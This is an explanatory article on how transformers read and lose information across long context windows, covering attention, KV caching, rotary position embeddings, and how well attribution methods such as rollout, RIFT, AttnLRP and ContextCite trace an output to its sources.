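# How transformers keep and lose information in the context window: the mechanistic evidence

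## What is a context window, and how does a transformer read from it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To write, it predicts one token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model accepts at once, according to its developer. The model can draw only on the text in the window and on what its weights retain from training. Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

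Context windows have become very large. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model. But a token in the window can have no effect on the answer, and models often use long inputs unevenly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have looked for the reasons by trying to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Understanding their findings requires some knowledge of how a transformer moves information from one token to another.

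### One token through one layer

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for that token, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

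A layer has two parts, attention and a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel; the 2017 transformer had eight per layer. Each head multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$ (what this position seeks), a key $k_i$ (what it offers for matching) and a value $v_i$ (what it passes on). The head then compares the query with the key of each position $j$ it may look at, and the match is the attention score:

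$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

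Last, the head takes the average of the values, weighted by these shares, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$ that brings it back to the width of the residual stream:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

All the heads add their outputs to the residual stream at position $i$. The MLP then multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. It does the same at every position, using only the vector at that position.

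Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack", because no information from earlier tokens can reach that position. In a full model, the prediction comes from the residual stream at the last position, and information from earlier text can reach that position only through attention heads. It can move there in several steps. For example, a head in an early layer can copy information from token 3 to token 50, and a head in a later layer can copy it from there to the last position.

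Elhage and colleagues also stress that an attention head does two separable things. Its query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. A head can therefore attend to the right token without copying anything useful from it.

### A head over four tokens

In this example with invented numbers, the text "code 7 ; code" is split into four tokens, and the model is at the fourth, about to predict a fifth. One head has queries and keys of four numbers each, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2, and its query at position 4 is (2, 2, 0, 0). Its values have only two numbers each, to keep the table small.

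| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | (1, 0) | (0.087, 0) |
| 7 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | (0, 10) | (0, 6.439) |
| ; | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | (4, 4) | (0.128, 0.128) |
| code | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | (2, 0) | (0.474, 0) |
| Sum | | | | 31.19 | 1.000 | | (0.689, 6.567) |

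The weighted average is (0.689, 6.567), which comes mostly from the value vector of "7". The output matrix maps this average to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position 4. If later parts of the model use it to raise the probability of "7", the model repeats the code.

The key at "7" can match a query from the word "code" because keys are computed from the residual stream, not from the bare token. A head in an earlier layer may already have added to that position the information that "code" came just before it.

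Softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. "7" scores one point more than the second "code", so it gets about 2.7 times the weight. Because the weights sum to one, adding a fifth token with a score of 2 would lower the weight of "7" from 0.64 to 0.52, even though its own score stays the same. This is a small example of attention dilution.

### Mask, cache and distance

The sums in the formulas stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced it by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. During training, the mask keeps the model from attending to the token it has to predict.

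The mask also keeps the vectors at earlier positions from changing as the text grows, because no position can receive anything from a later one. If a question comes after a long document, the document's vectors are computed at every layer without the question, and the question's tokens can get information about the document only from those vectors.

It also means that the model can store keys and values instead of recomputing them. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (Mai and Kim, 2026) describes the procedure. At each step of generation, the model computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token only. It adds the key and value to those stored from earlier tokens, and the new query attends to the whole store, which is called the KV cache. The cache saves a lot of computation but uses a lot of memory, because it grows in proportion to the length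 of the text. A model with 32 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer and 128 numbers in each vector has to store 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 17 gigabytes.

The score formula doesn't depend on position, so a key would get the same score whether it was two places back or two thousand. The 2017 transformer encoded position by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is the most common method for standard attention today, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026).

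RoPE takes the numbers of each query and key in pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$ it rotates pair number $\ell$ by the angle $i\theta_\ell$, where

$$\theta_\ell = b^{-2\ell/d}, \quad \ell = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1$$

and $b$ is a fixed base, often 10,000. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and on the angle between them. Rotating the query by $i\theta_\ell$ and the key by $j\theta_\ell$ changes that angle by $(i-j)\theta_\ell$, so the positions themselves drop out and only the distance is left. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) contains the general proof: shift query and key by the same number of places and the score stays as it was. The same two vectors match equally well at positions 7 and 10 and at positions 1,007 and 1,010.

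The pairs rotate at very different speeds. With a base of 10,000 and 128 numbers per head, the fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. If a model is trained only on short texts, its slow pairs never complete a circle during training, so longer distances produce angles it hasn't learned to handle. RoPE doesn't rotate the value vectors, so distance affects how much weight a head gives a token but not the information it reads from that token.

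### Three limits that share the word "window"

People use "window" for at least three different limits, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

One limit is the training length, the longest sequence the model saw in training. The model can still process longer texts because RoPE supplies an angle for any distance, but the results may be poor. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a native context of about 32,000 tokens, to identify the document in its input that answers a query. On queries from MS MARCO, a collection of passages and search queries, its accuracy fell from 95.8% at about 45,000 tokens to 0.2% at about a million. Some of that drop occurs because the task gets harder with more documents to choose from, but a conventional search system built on the same model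 was still right for 20.2% of queries.

The advertised context window is the maximum number of tokens the system accepts, according to the developer's documentation. Of the three open models that Mai and Kim tested, Llama 3.1 8B has a window of 128,000 tokens, and Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3-8B have windows of 32,000. The effective context length is how far into that window the model still passes a given test, and it is often shorter. The advertised number may also include output. For example, OpenAI's 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra consist of at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output.

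To save memory, some systems delete the keys and values of old tokens from the cache, which is called eviction. An evicted token can still be well inside the advertised window, but later tokens can no longer attend to it. Tokens that attended to it before it was evicted may still carry some of what it contributed. Other systems use architectures that restrict attention to recent tokens by design. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, does this in most of its layers. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) describes its pattern as three layers that attend only to the last 2,048 tokens, followed by one that attends to everything.

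### What counts as evidence

Much of the disagreement about long contexts comes from people comparing different kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence consists only of a model's inputs and outputs. The standard example is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester then repeats this with the needle at other depths and in texts of other lengths.

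DeLise and Cromelin ran a version of this test on five open models. Their prompt states a secret code, continues with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ends by asking for the code. They compared the scores each model gave four candidate codes, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. With the full prompt, the models were nearly perfect. When they received only the last 512 tokens, which began just after the code, accuracy averaged 24.4%. This shows that the right answers came from the code and not from some regularity in the filler.

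Passing a needle test shows that the information reached the output in usable form, but not how it got there or whether the model could handle a less artificial task. MSA-4B, a model built for inputs of several million tokens, had near-perfect needle scores in its developers' own report. But when Gollapudi and colleagues gave it 10,000 passages from MS MARCO, many of them chosen as near misses, it found the right one for 16.0% of queries. Failures are also hard to interpret because, as DeLise and Cromelin note, a stored vector may contain information that the model cannot use to answer the particular question.

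Gollapudi and colleagues recorded the attention scores at the last token before the answer and checked which document each head scored highest. At every size they tried, individual heads scored the right document highest more often than the model named it in its answer. A behavioural test could not have found this. It is less clear whether the model could have used this information, because one of their counts treats a layer as correct if any one of its 16 heads is right, and identifying that head requires the experimenters' answer key.

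Attention weights are the easiest internal quantity to read off and probably the easiest to overinterpret. In the four-token example, ";" has little more than a third of the weight of the first "code", yet it adds about twice as much to the average because its value vector is longer. Mai and Kim found the same mismatch in Mistral 7B, where some tokens with very low weights had large values. In their survey of interpretability methods, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report that researchers have generally considered attention weights unfaithful as explanations of what a model does. Even a perfect account of what one head wrote would not show whether any later computation depended on it.

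To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change something inside the model and run it again. Ablation switches off a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another run. Suppose one prompt gives the secret code as "ER" and an otherwise identical prompt gives it as "NG". We copy the residual stream at one position and layer from the "ER" run into the "NG" run, then let the rest of the model compute as usual. If the answer switches to "ER", the copied vector carried the code and the later layers used it. These interventions provide the strongest evidence available on how a model uses its context.

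Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing a component's output with zeros or random noise can put the network into states that never occur naturally, so a failure may reflect the odd state more than the missing component. Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. Patching with vectors from a real run avoids the worst of the unnatural states, but it can only detect what differs between the two runs. Swapping "ER" for "NG" can locate the vectors that carry the identity of the code, but not those that carry information common to both runs, such as the question itself or the fact that a code exists.

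## How can one trace which earlier tokens shaped an output?

Attribution methods assign each earlier token a share of the credit for an output. Attention weights from the last position don't reliably measure that share, although the model already computes them and they sum to one. A weight ignores the size of the value vector, as ";" in the four-token example showed. In later layers, a weight also doesn't correspond to a single token, because a head that attends to position 3 may be reading information that an earlier head copied there from token 1. The weights also leave out the residual path, although the vector already at a position can be much larger than anything a head adds to it.

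### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output before large language models were common. Jain and Wallace opened the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*, a study of text classifiers and question-answering systems, mostly recurrent networks with one attention layer. According to *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026), the study found that attention weights correlated only weakly with measures of how sensitive the output was to each word, and that randomising the weights sometimes barely changed accuracy. Jain and Wallace argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

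Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding other weights that give the same prediction doesn't refute the first set. They also objected that the experiment had altered the weights one example at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. They instead trained whole models to attend differently while predicting the same labels. The resulting weights were less useful than the originals when plugged into a simple separate classifier, so the original weights did contain information about the task.

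The reply defends using attention weights as evidence of a token's influence, which is a weaker claim than saying that a token with a weight of 0.3 deserves 30% of the credit. Neither paper settles much about models with dozens of layers. Researchers have since focused mostly on the more practical question of which score best predicts how the output changes when someone edits the input text.

### Rollout over three tokens

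Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tackled the mixing between layers. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $A$, whose row $i$ contains the weights from position $i$. It then adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual path, halves the result so that each row still sums to one, and multiplies the matrices of all layers:

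$$W_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1$$

Row $t$ and column $s$ of the product give the share of token $s$ in the final vector at position $t$.

Take three tokens and two layers, and let every position spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

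Six routes lead to the last position. The share of each route is the product of its two weights:

| Start → after layer 1 → after layer 2 | Attention only | With residual path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 3 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 1 → 3 → 3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| **Token 1 in total** | **0.61** | **0.32** |
| 2 → 2 → 3 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 2 → 3 → 3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| **Token 2 in total** | **0.28** | **0.24** |
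| 3 → 3 → 3 (**token 3 in total**) | **0.11** | **0.44** |

Every head here attends equally to all the tokens available to it. Even so, when we leave out the residual path, token 1 gets 0.61 of the credit, largely because it has three routes to the last position and token 3 has only one. When we include the residual path, token 3 gets 0.44. The factor of one half used to weight the residual path is a convention, not a value measured in the model.

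In a deep model, the number of routes outweighs the effect of the residual path. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) counted the routes to the answer position in a 28-layer model, finding 28 from the token just before it and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 places back. They then correlated rollout scores with each token's closeness to the answer position in two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters. After two layers the correlation was 0.59, so recent tokens scored higher, as token 3 does in the example. After all 28 layers it was −0.66, so early tokens scored higher. Other researchers use the same residual-aware product as a theory of position bias in the models themselves, so some of this bias toward early tokens may be real. But rollout was a poor guide to which words mattered in Jin and colleagues' tests.

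### All routes or the best one

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in the same paper, treats each entry of $W$ as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is its maximum flow, the largest amount that can run from the token to the output position without exceeding any capacity. Attention flow still adds up parallel routes, so it doesn't remove the advantage of early tokens.

RIFT, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, treats the entries as electrical conductances and looks for the single best route. An entry of 1/6 has a resistance of 6. The method adds the resistances along each route, takes the route with the smallest total, and inverts it:

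$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\min_P \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} 1/W_\ell(j_\ell, j_{\ell-1})}$$

where $P$ is a route that starts at token $s$, visits position $j_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, and ends at the output position. For token 1 in the example, the best route stays in place for one layer (resistance 1) and then jumps to position 3 (resistance 6), so the score is 1/7.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
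|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, with residual path | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| Attention flow | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| RIFT | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.333 |

The last position attends equally to tokens 1 and 2, and only RIFT scores them almost equally.

Jin and colleagues tested the methods by replacing words and measuring the effect. In each of 576 prompts, they replaced each of 12 words with a random word of the same kind, then repeated this with a different random word. They compared each method's ranking of the 12 words with the ranking by measured effect, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across nine datasets and four models, RIFT averaged between 0.52 and 0.68, while rollout, attention flow and plain distance never exceeded 0.37. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts,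 so it carried almost no information beyond their order. The measured effects are also noisy, as two different replacements of the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71.

RIFT's result is weaker evidence about long contexts than it looks. The longest prompt had 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and no model had more than four billion parameters. Much of the correlation also comes from separating the relevant words from the rest. On the synthetic tasks, a ranking that only marked which words were in the relevant records would have scored 0.65 to 0.70.

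Jin and colleagues also tried scoring each token by the largest attention weight that the answer position gives it in any layer. This single raw weight trailed RIFT by only 0.03 to 0.20, and in every dataset it beat rollout, the standard way to combine weights across layers. Rollout probably did worse because there was little mixing to trace. In 94–100% of prompts, the best route from the token that held the answer reached the answer position in a single jump.

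### Following the vectors instead of the weights

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) corrected for the size of what a head copies. Their norm-based weighting replaces the attention weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that position $i$ actually receives from position $j$:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert$$

If we leave out the output matrix in the four-token example, ";" scores 0.18 and the first "code" scores 0.09, the reverse of their order by weight. Yet when Jin and colleagues built value norms into RIFT, it did about as well as before on the synthetic tasks and slightly worse on Wikipedia text. One weakness is that length ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even though they cancel each other.

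Information flow routes, a method that Ferrando and Voita published in 2024, takes direction into account. After a layer's attention step, the vector $y$ at a position is a sum of parts $z_k$: the old residual vector, plus one part for each head and each position it read from. The method gives each part a share according to how much closer it brings the sum to $y$:

$$\text{share}(z_k) = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad p_k = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_k \rVert_1\big)$$

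Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A part that works against the sum gets a share of zero. The procedure starts at the last position in the last layer, keeps the parts with large shares, and repeats the calculation for the vectors those parts came from, until it reaches the embeddings.

These shares explain how the final vector was formed, without accounting for which answer it favoured. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) showed this with prompts that contain several names. Information flow routes gave a name 7.2% of the credit both for predicting that name and for predicting a different one.

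AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) starts from the answer instead. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the model's score for the answer token as a stock of "relevance" and passes it backwards, layer by layer, under a conservation rule:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}$$

No layer may create or destroy relevance. Where a number is the sum of several inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If 10 is the sum of 12 and −2 and carries 5 units of relevance, the inputs get 6 and −1. Negative relevance means the input counted against the answer. Where two quantities multiply, as attention weights and values do, AttnLRP splits the relevance between them. It approximates the softmax by a linear function around its actual value, so relevance isn't perfectly conserved there.

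The scores depend on which such rules are used. Suzuki and colleagues add that each new kind of operation in a model needs a new rule. Proportional sharing also becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. If inputs of 100 and −99 add up to 1, proportional sharing splits one unit of relevance into 100 and −99 units.

Rollout and information flow routes take the attention pattern as given, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does. All of these methods also measure contribution in the actual run, which can differ from causal effect. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with their own backward method on GPT-2 small, using a task for which earlier intervention experiments had identified the responsible heads. The model has to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". On matched prompts in which no name repeats, the known components in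 layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the traced sources. Components in the first layer got high credit on both kinds of prompt. They contribute to everything, much like a constant, so their high credit doesn't show that they perform the task.

### When the model writes before it answers

Methods from 2024 and earlier mostly explain a single output token. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before answering, and the answer may draw mainly on that text. In that case, attribution correctly points to the last few sentences of that text but doesn't show which part of the original document mattered.

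FlashTrace (Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores the sources of a whole span of output at once. Some of the credit goes to the prompt and some to the reasoning. The method then traces the credited reasoning tokens back to their own sources, weighting each token by the credit it received, and repeats this for a small number of steps. FlowTracer (Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from attention and sends a flow through it towards the answer. The flow is conserved, so credit entering a reasoning token has to come from somewhere earlier.

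*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations between a user and a tool-calling agent. It takes any scoring method and applies it turn by turn, tracing each intermediate turn back through its own context. On TauBench, a collection of such conversations, one-step attribution with two attention-based scorers found 18% of the annotated source turns on average, while the turn-by-turn version found 87%. One-step attribution gave no credit at all to more than four-fifths of the true source turns two steps away from the target.

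Adding up all the paths from an output back to its input can reveal evidence that direct attribution misses. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from their work on models that read images as well as text. The crucial evidence was an officer's cap in the picture, which direct attribution ranked 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. Jin and colleagues found that adding up all routes ruins attribution, but their routes run through the layers of one forward pass, where even uniform attention creates enormous numbers of them. Yuan and colleagues instead add up paths that run from one written token to the next. They also first subtract the average contribution of each kind of input, so a token gets credit only for what distinguishes it from the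 others.

On MMStar, a set of questions about images, Yuan and colleagues compared eight methods by removing the highest-ranked image and text tokens first and measuring how quickly the original response became improbable. Lower scores are better. Their method scored 0.180, FlashTrace 0.204, AttnLRP 0.219, information flow routes 0.222, FlowTracer 0.226 and rollout 0.273. FlowTracer's model of the reasoning therefore brought no gain over AttnLRP and information flow routes, both from 2024, at least on this benchmark.

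### Removing text and measuring the effect

Another approach is to change the context and see whether the output changes. The simplest version removes one token at a time and records how much the probability of the original answer falls. This measures each token's effect directly, without a theory of how information travels through the model, but it requires a forward pass per token. Jin and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds per prompt for Wikipedia paragraphs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with about a millisecond for RIFT.

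Removing tokens one at a time takes too much computation on long texts. A text of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 runs, and each run takes much longer than it would on a short text. The KV cache saves computation only for the tokens before the removed one. Every later position could have attended to the removed token, so the model has to recompute the vectors at those positions.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs. It divides the context into sentences, removes a random subset, and computes the probability of the original response. After repeating this for many random subsets, it fits a linear model that predicts the effect on this probability from which sentences remained. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. Because the fitting method favors solutions with few non-zero coefficients, ContextCite needs far fewer runs than a long text has tokens, but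 each run still has to process the remaining text.

Redundant passages mislead both versions. Suppose two passages state the same code, and the model answers correctly if it sees at least one of them. Removing either one changes nothing, so one-at-a-time removal gives both a score of zero, although the answer came from them. Random subsets do better. Suppose ContextCite keeps each passage with probability one half. With $n$ copies of the fact, the coefficient of one copy is the difference that its presence makes on average:

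$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{kept}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{removed}) = 1 - \big(1 - 2^{-(n-1)}\big) = 2^{-(n-1)}$$

The more often a document repeats a fact, the less credit any one passage gets for it. A single copy gets a score of 1, each of two copies gets 1/2, and each of five copies gets 1/16. ContextCite fits the log-odds of the response rather than its probability, which rescales these scores but doesn't change the pattern. Its fitting method also favors zero coefficients, which can reduce the small scores to zero.

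The opposite error occurs when an answer requires two passages together. Removing either one eliminates the answer, so removing them one at a time gives each full credit.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines removal with a backward trace. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the real context and once with the context tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then works backwards through the network to divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the tokens. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 5, so that their product rises by 2.8, from 0.2 to 3. The change in the weight gets 0.4 times the average value of 3, which is 1.2. The change in the value gets 4 times the average weight of 0.4, which is 1.6. These parts add up to exactly 2.8. Every operation follows a rule of this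 kind, so the scores of all tokens add up to the measured difference. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. Using averages to split the change between weight and value is again a convention, and a context full of end-of-text markers is very unlike normal text.

### Which methods pass the tests

Most tests of faithfulness are deletion tests, which remove tokens from the highest-ranked down and measure how quickly the probability of the original output falls. Another common test keeps only the top-ranked tokens and checks whether the output stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran a deletion test on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small, comparing removal from the top of the ranking with removal from the bottom. The area between the two probability curves was 0.085 for their own method, 0.084 for information flow routes, 0.066 for AttnLRP and −0.001 for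 a random ranking.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, got a very different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their score is the probability that remains when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, minus the probability that remains when those tokens are removed, averaged over different numbers of tokens. On short factual sentences, a random ranking scored 8.6, rollout 2.5 and information flow routes −4.3. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, rollout scored 28.9 and information flow routes 12.4, compared with 1.8 for a random ranking. But the plain average of the last position's attention weights, which both methods are meant to correct, scored 72.4, close to the 74.8 of the paper's own method. The two studies differ in model, text and scoring, so it isn't clear why information flow routes did well in one and poorly in the other.

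Liang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of tracing methods for reasoning text, testing seven methods on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B. They scored each method with a deletion test and by how much of the known evidence appeared in its top-ranked text. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the second score is the fraction of questions for which a method's top-ranked 30% of the text contained every supporting sentence.

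| Method | Deletion score on HotpotQA (lower is better) | All evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.133 | 35.4% |
| AttnLRP | 0.155 | 87.5% |
| Information flow routes | 0.075 | 85.4% |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 75.0% |
| DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 85.4% |

AttnLRP had the best evidence score of all seven methods but the worst deletion score. Its lead over DeltaTrace on evidence was only one question out of 48, but the results of the two tests differ greatly. A method can find the sentences a human would cite and still misidentify the tokens the model's response depends on, and the reverse also happens.

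The perturbation method's low evidence score may come from redundancy. The method removes parts of the prompt but keeps the response fixed. Because the written reasoning often restates the facts it used, later parts of the response remain probable even when their source is removed from the prompt.

In all of these papers the new method ranks first or close to it, so the results for the older methods are probably more reliable. Methods also commonly disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a word to be absent. The word can be deleted, masked or replaced with another word, and a method can do well under one of these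 interventions and badly under another.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, avoided the problem by building cases in which they knew the source of the answer. One passage claims, falsely, that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. The model's own memory says Newport. If it answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. Other cases contain two passages with different false answers, so the answer identifies the passage. They ran five models of up to seven billion parameters on four datasets and compared four methods:

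- feature ablation, which masks one token at a time
- integrated gradients, which adds up the answer's sensitivity to each token as the input changes gradually from padding to the real text
- the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer
- their own method, MechLight, which finds the head that most favours the given answer over its rival and uses that head's attention weights

Researchers used the scores of the top five tokens to predict whether a model had relied on a single conflicting passage or on its memory. Feature ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty and MechLight 16.5%. Integrated gradients and last-layer attention removed only about 9%, even though both had done well on deletion tests. With two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% and feature ablation 17.9%, so even the best method left most of the uncertainty.

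MechLight has an advantage here that it wouldn't have in ordinary use, because it is given both candidate answers and uses a different head depending on which one the model gave. Some of its ability to separate the cases may come from that choice of head.

Sun and colleagues found that every attribution method they tested got worse as the passages got longer. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later one, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. These biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so the content didn't cause them. Since the methods favoured opposite positions on the same models, at least some of the bias must come from the methods. If one of them assigns most of the credit to the start or end of a prompt, that alone isn't evidence that the model used the text there.

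## How can one explain why an attention head looked where it did?

Suppose a head at the end of a prompt puts most of its attention on one earlier word and copies that word into the answer. An attribution method can correctly give the word most of the credit without explaining why the head attended to it and not to its neighbour. A head's QK circuit (its queries and keys) determines where it attends, and its OV circuit (its values and outputs) does the copying. In a multiple-choice question, the difficult part is mostly in the QK circuit, because once a head attends to the right option, it only has to copy a letter.

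### Features and attribution graphs

The numbers in a query or key vector mean little individually, and so do most neurons in an MLP, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a residual vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions:

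$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, u_f$$

Each direction $u_f$ is a feature, $z_f$ is its activation (how strongly it is present), and $b$ is a constant. The training penalises active features, so nearly all activations are zero for any one token. Researchers look at the text that activates a feature and give the feature a label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The label is their interpretation and can be wrong.

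A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoders. The most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of test cases. They excluded easy cases, where the original model was more than 80% confident, and cases the original model got wrong.

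For a single prompt, researchers can measure the transcoder's error and add it back as a correction. They then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections (called error nodes) and the candidate outputs. Each edge gives the amount that one node adds to another, which is the source's activation times a fixed weight.

Edges add up only if the effects between features are linear, and the softmax isn't linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. A head with frozen attention weights computes a fixed weighted average, so doubling a feature at token 3 doubles its contribution to the head's output at token 50. In the real model, doubling the feature could also change where the head attends, and the graph leaves that effect out.

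One prompt from Ameisen and colleagues gives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the start of its acronym, which the model completes with "DAG". The graph traces this to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" has almost no influence, and they suspect it mainly affects where heads attend. Freezing remains common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 paper on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, also uses it.

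On some prompts, the omission leaves almost nothing to learn from the graph. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the name, as anyone could have guessed from the prompt.

### Expanding a score into pairs of features

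Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with a method they call QK attribution. It relies on the fact that queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream. If the residual vector is a sum of features, the query and the key are sums as well:

$$q_i = q_0 + \sum_f z_f\, q_f, \qquad k_j = k_0 + \sum_g z_g\, k_g$$

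Here $q_f$ is feature $f$'s direction multiplied by the head's query matrix, and $k_g$ is feature $g$'s direction multiplied by its key matrix. The activations $z_f$ belong to position $i$ and the activations $z_g$ to position $j$. The leftovers $q_0$ and $k_0$ contain the constant and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Multiplying out the dot product gives the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_{f,g} z_f z_g\, q_f \cdot k_g + \sum_f z_f\, q_f \cdot k_0 + \sum_g z_g\, q_0 \cdot k_g + q_0 \cdot k_0\Big)$$

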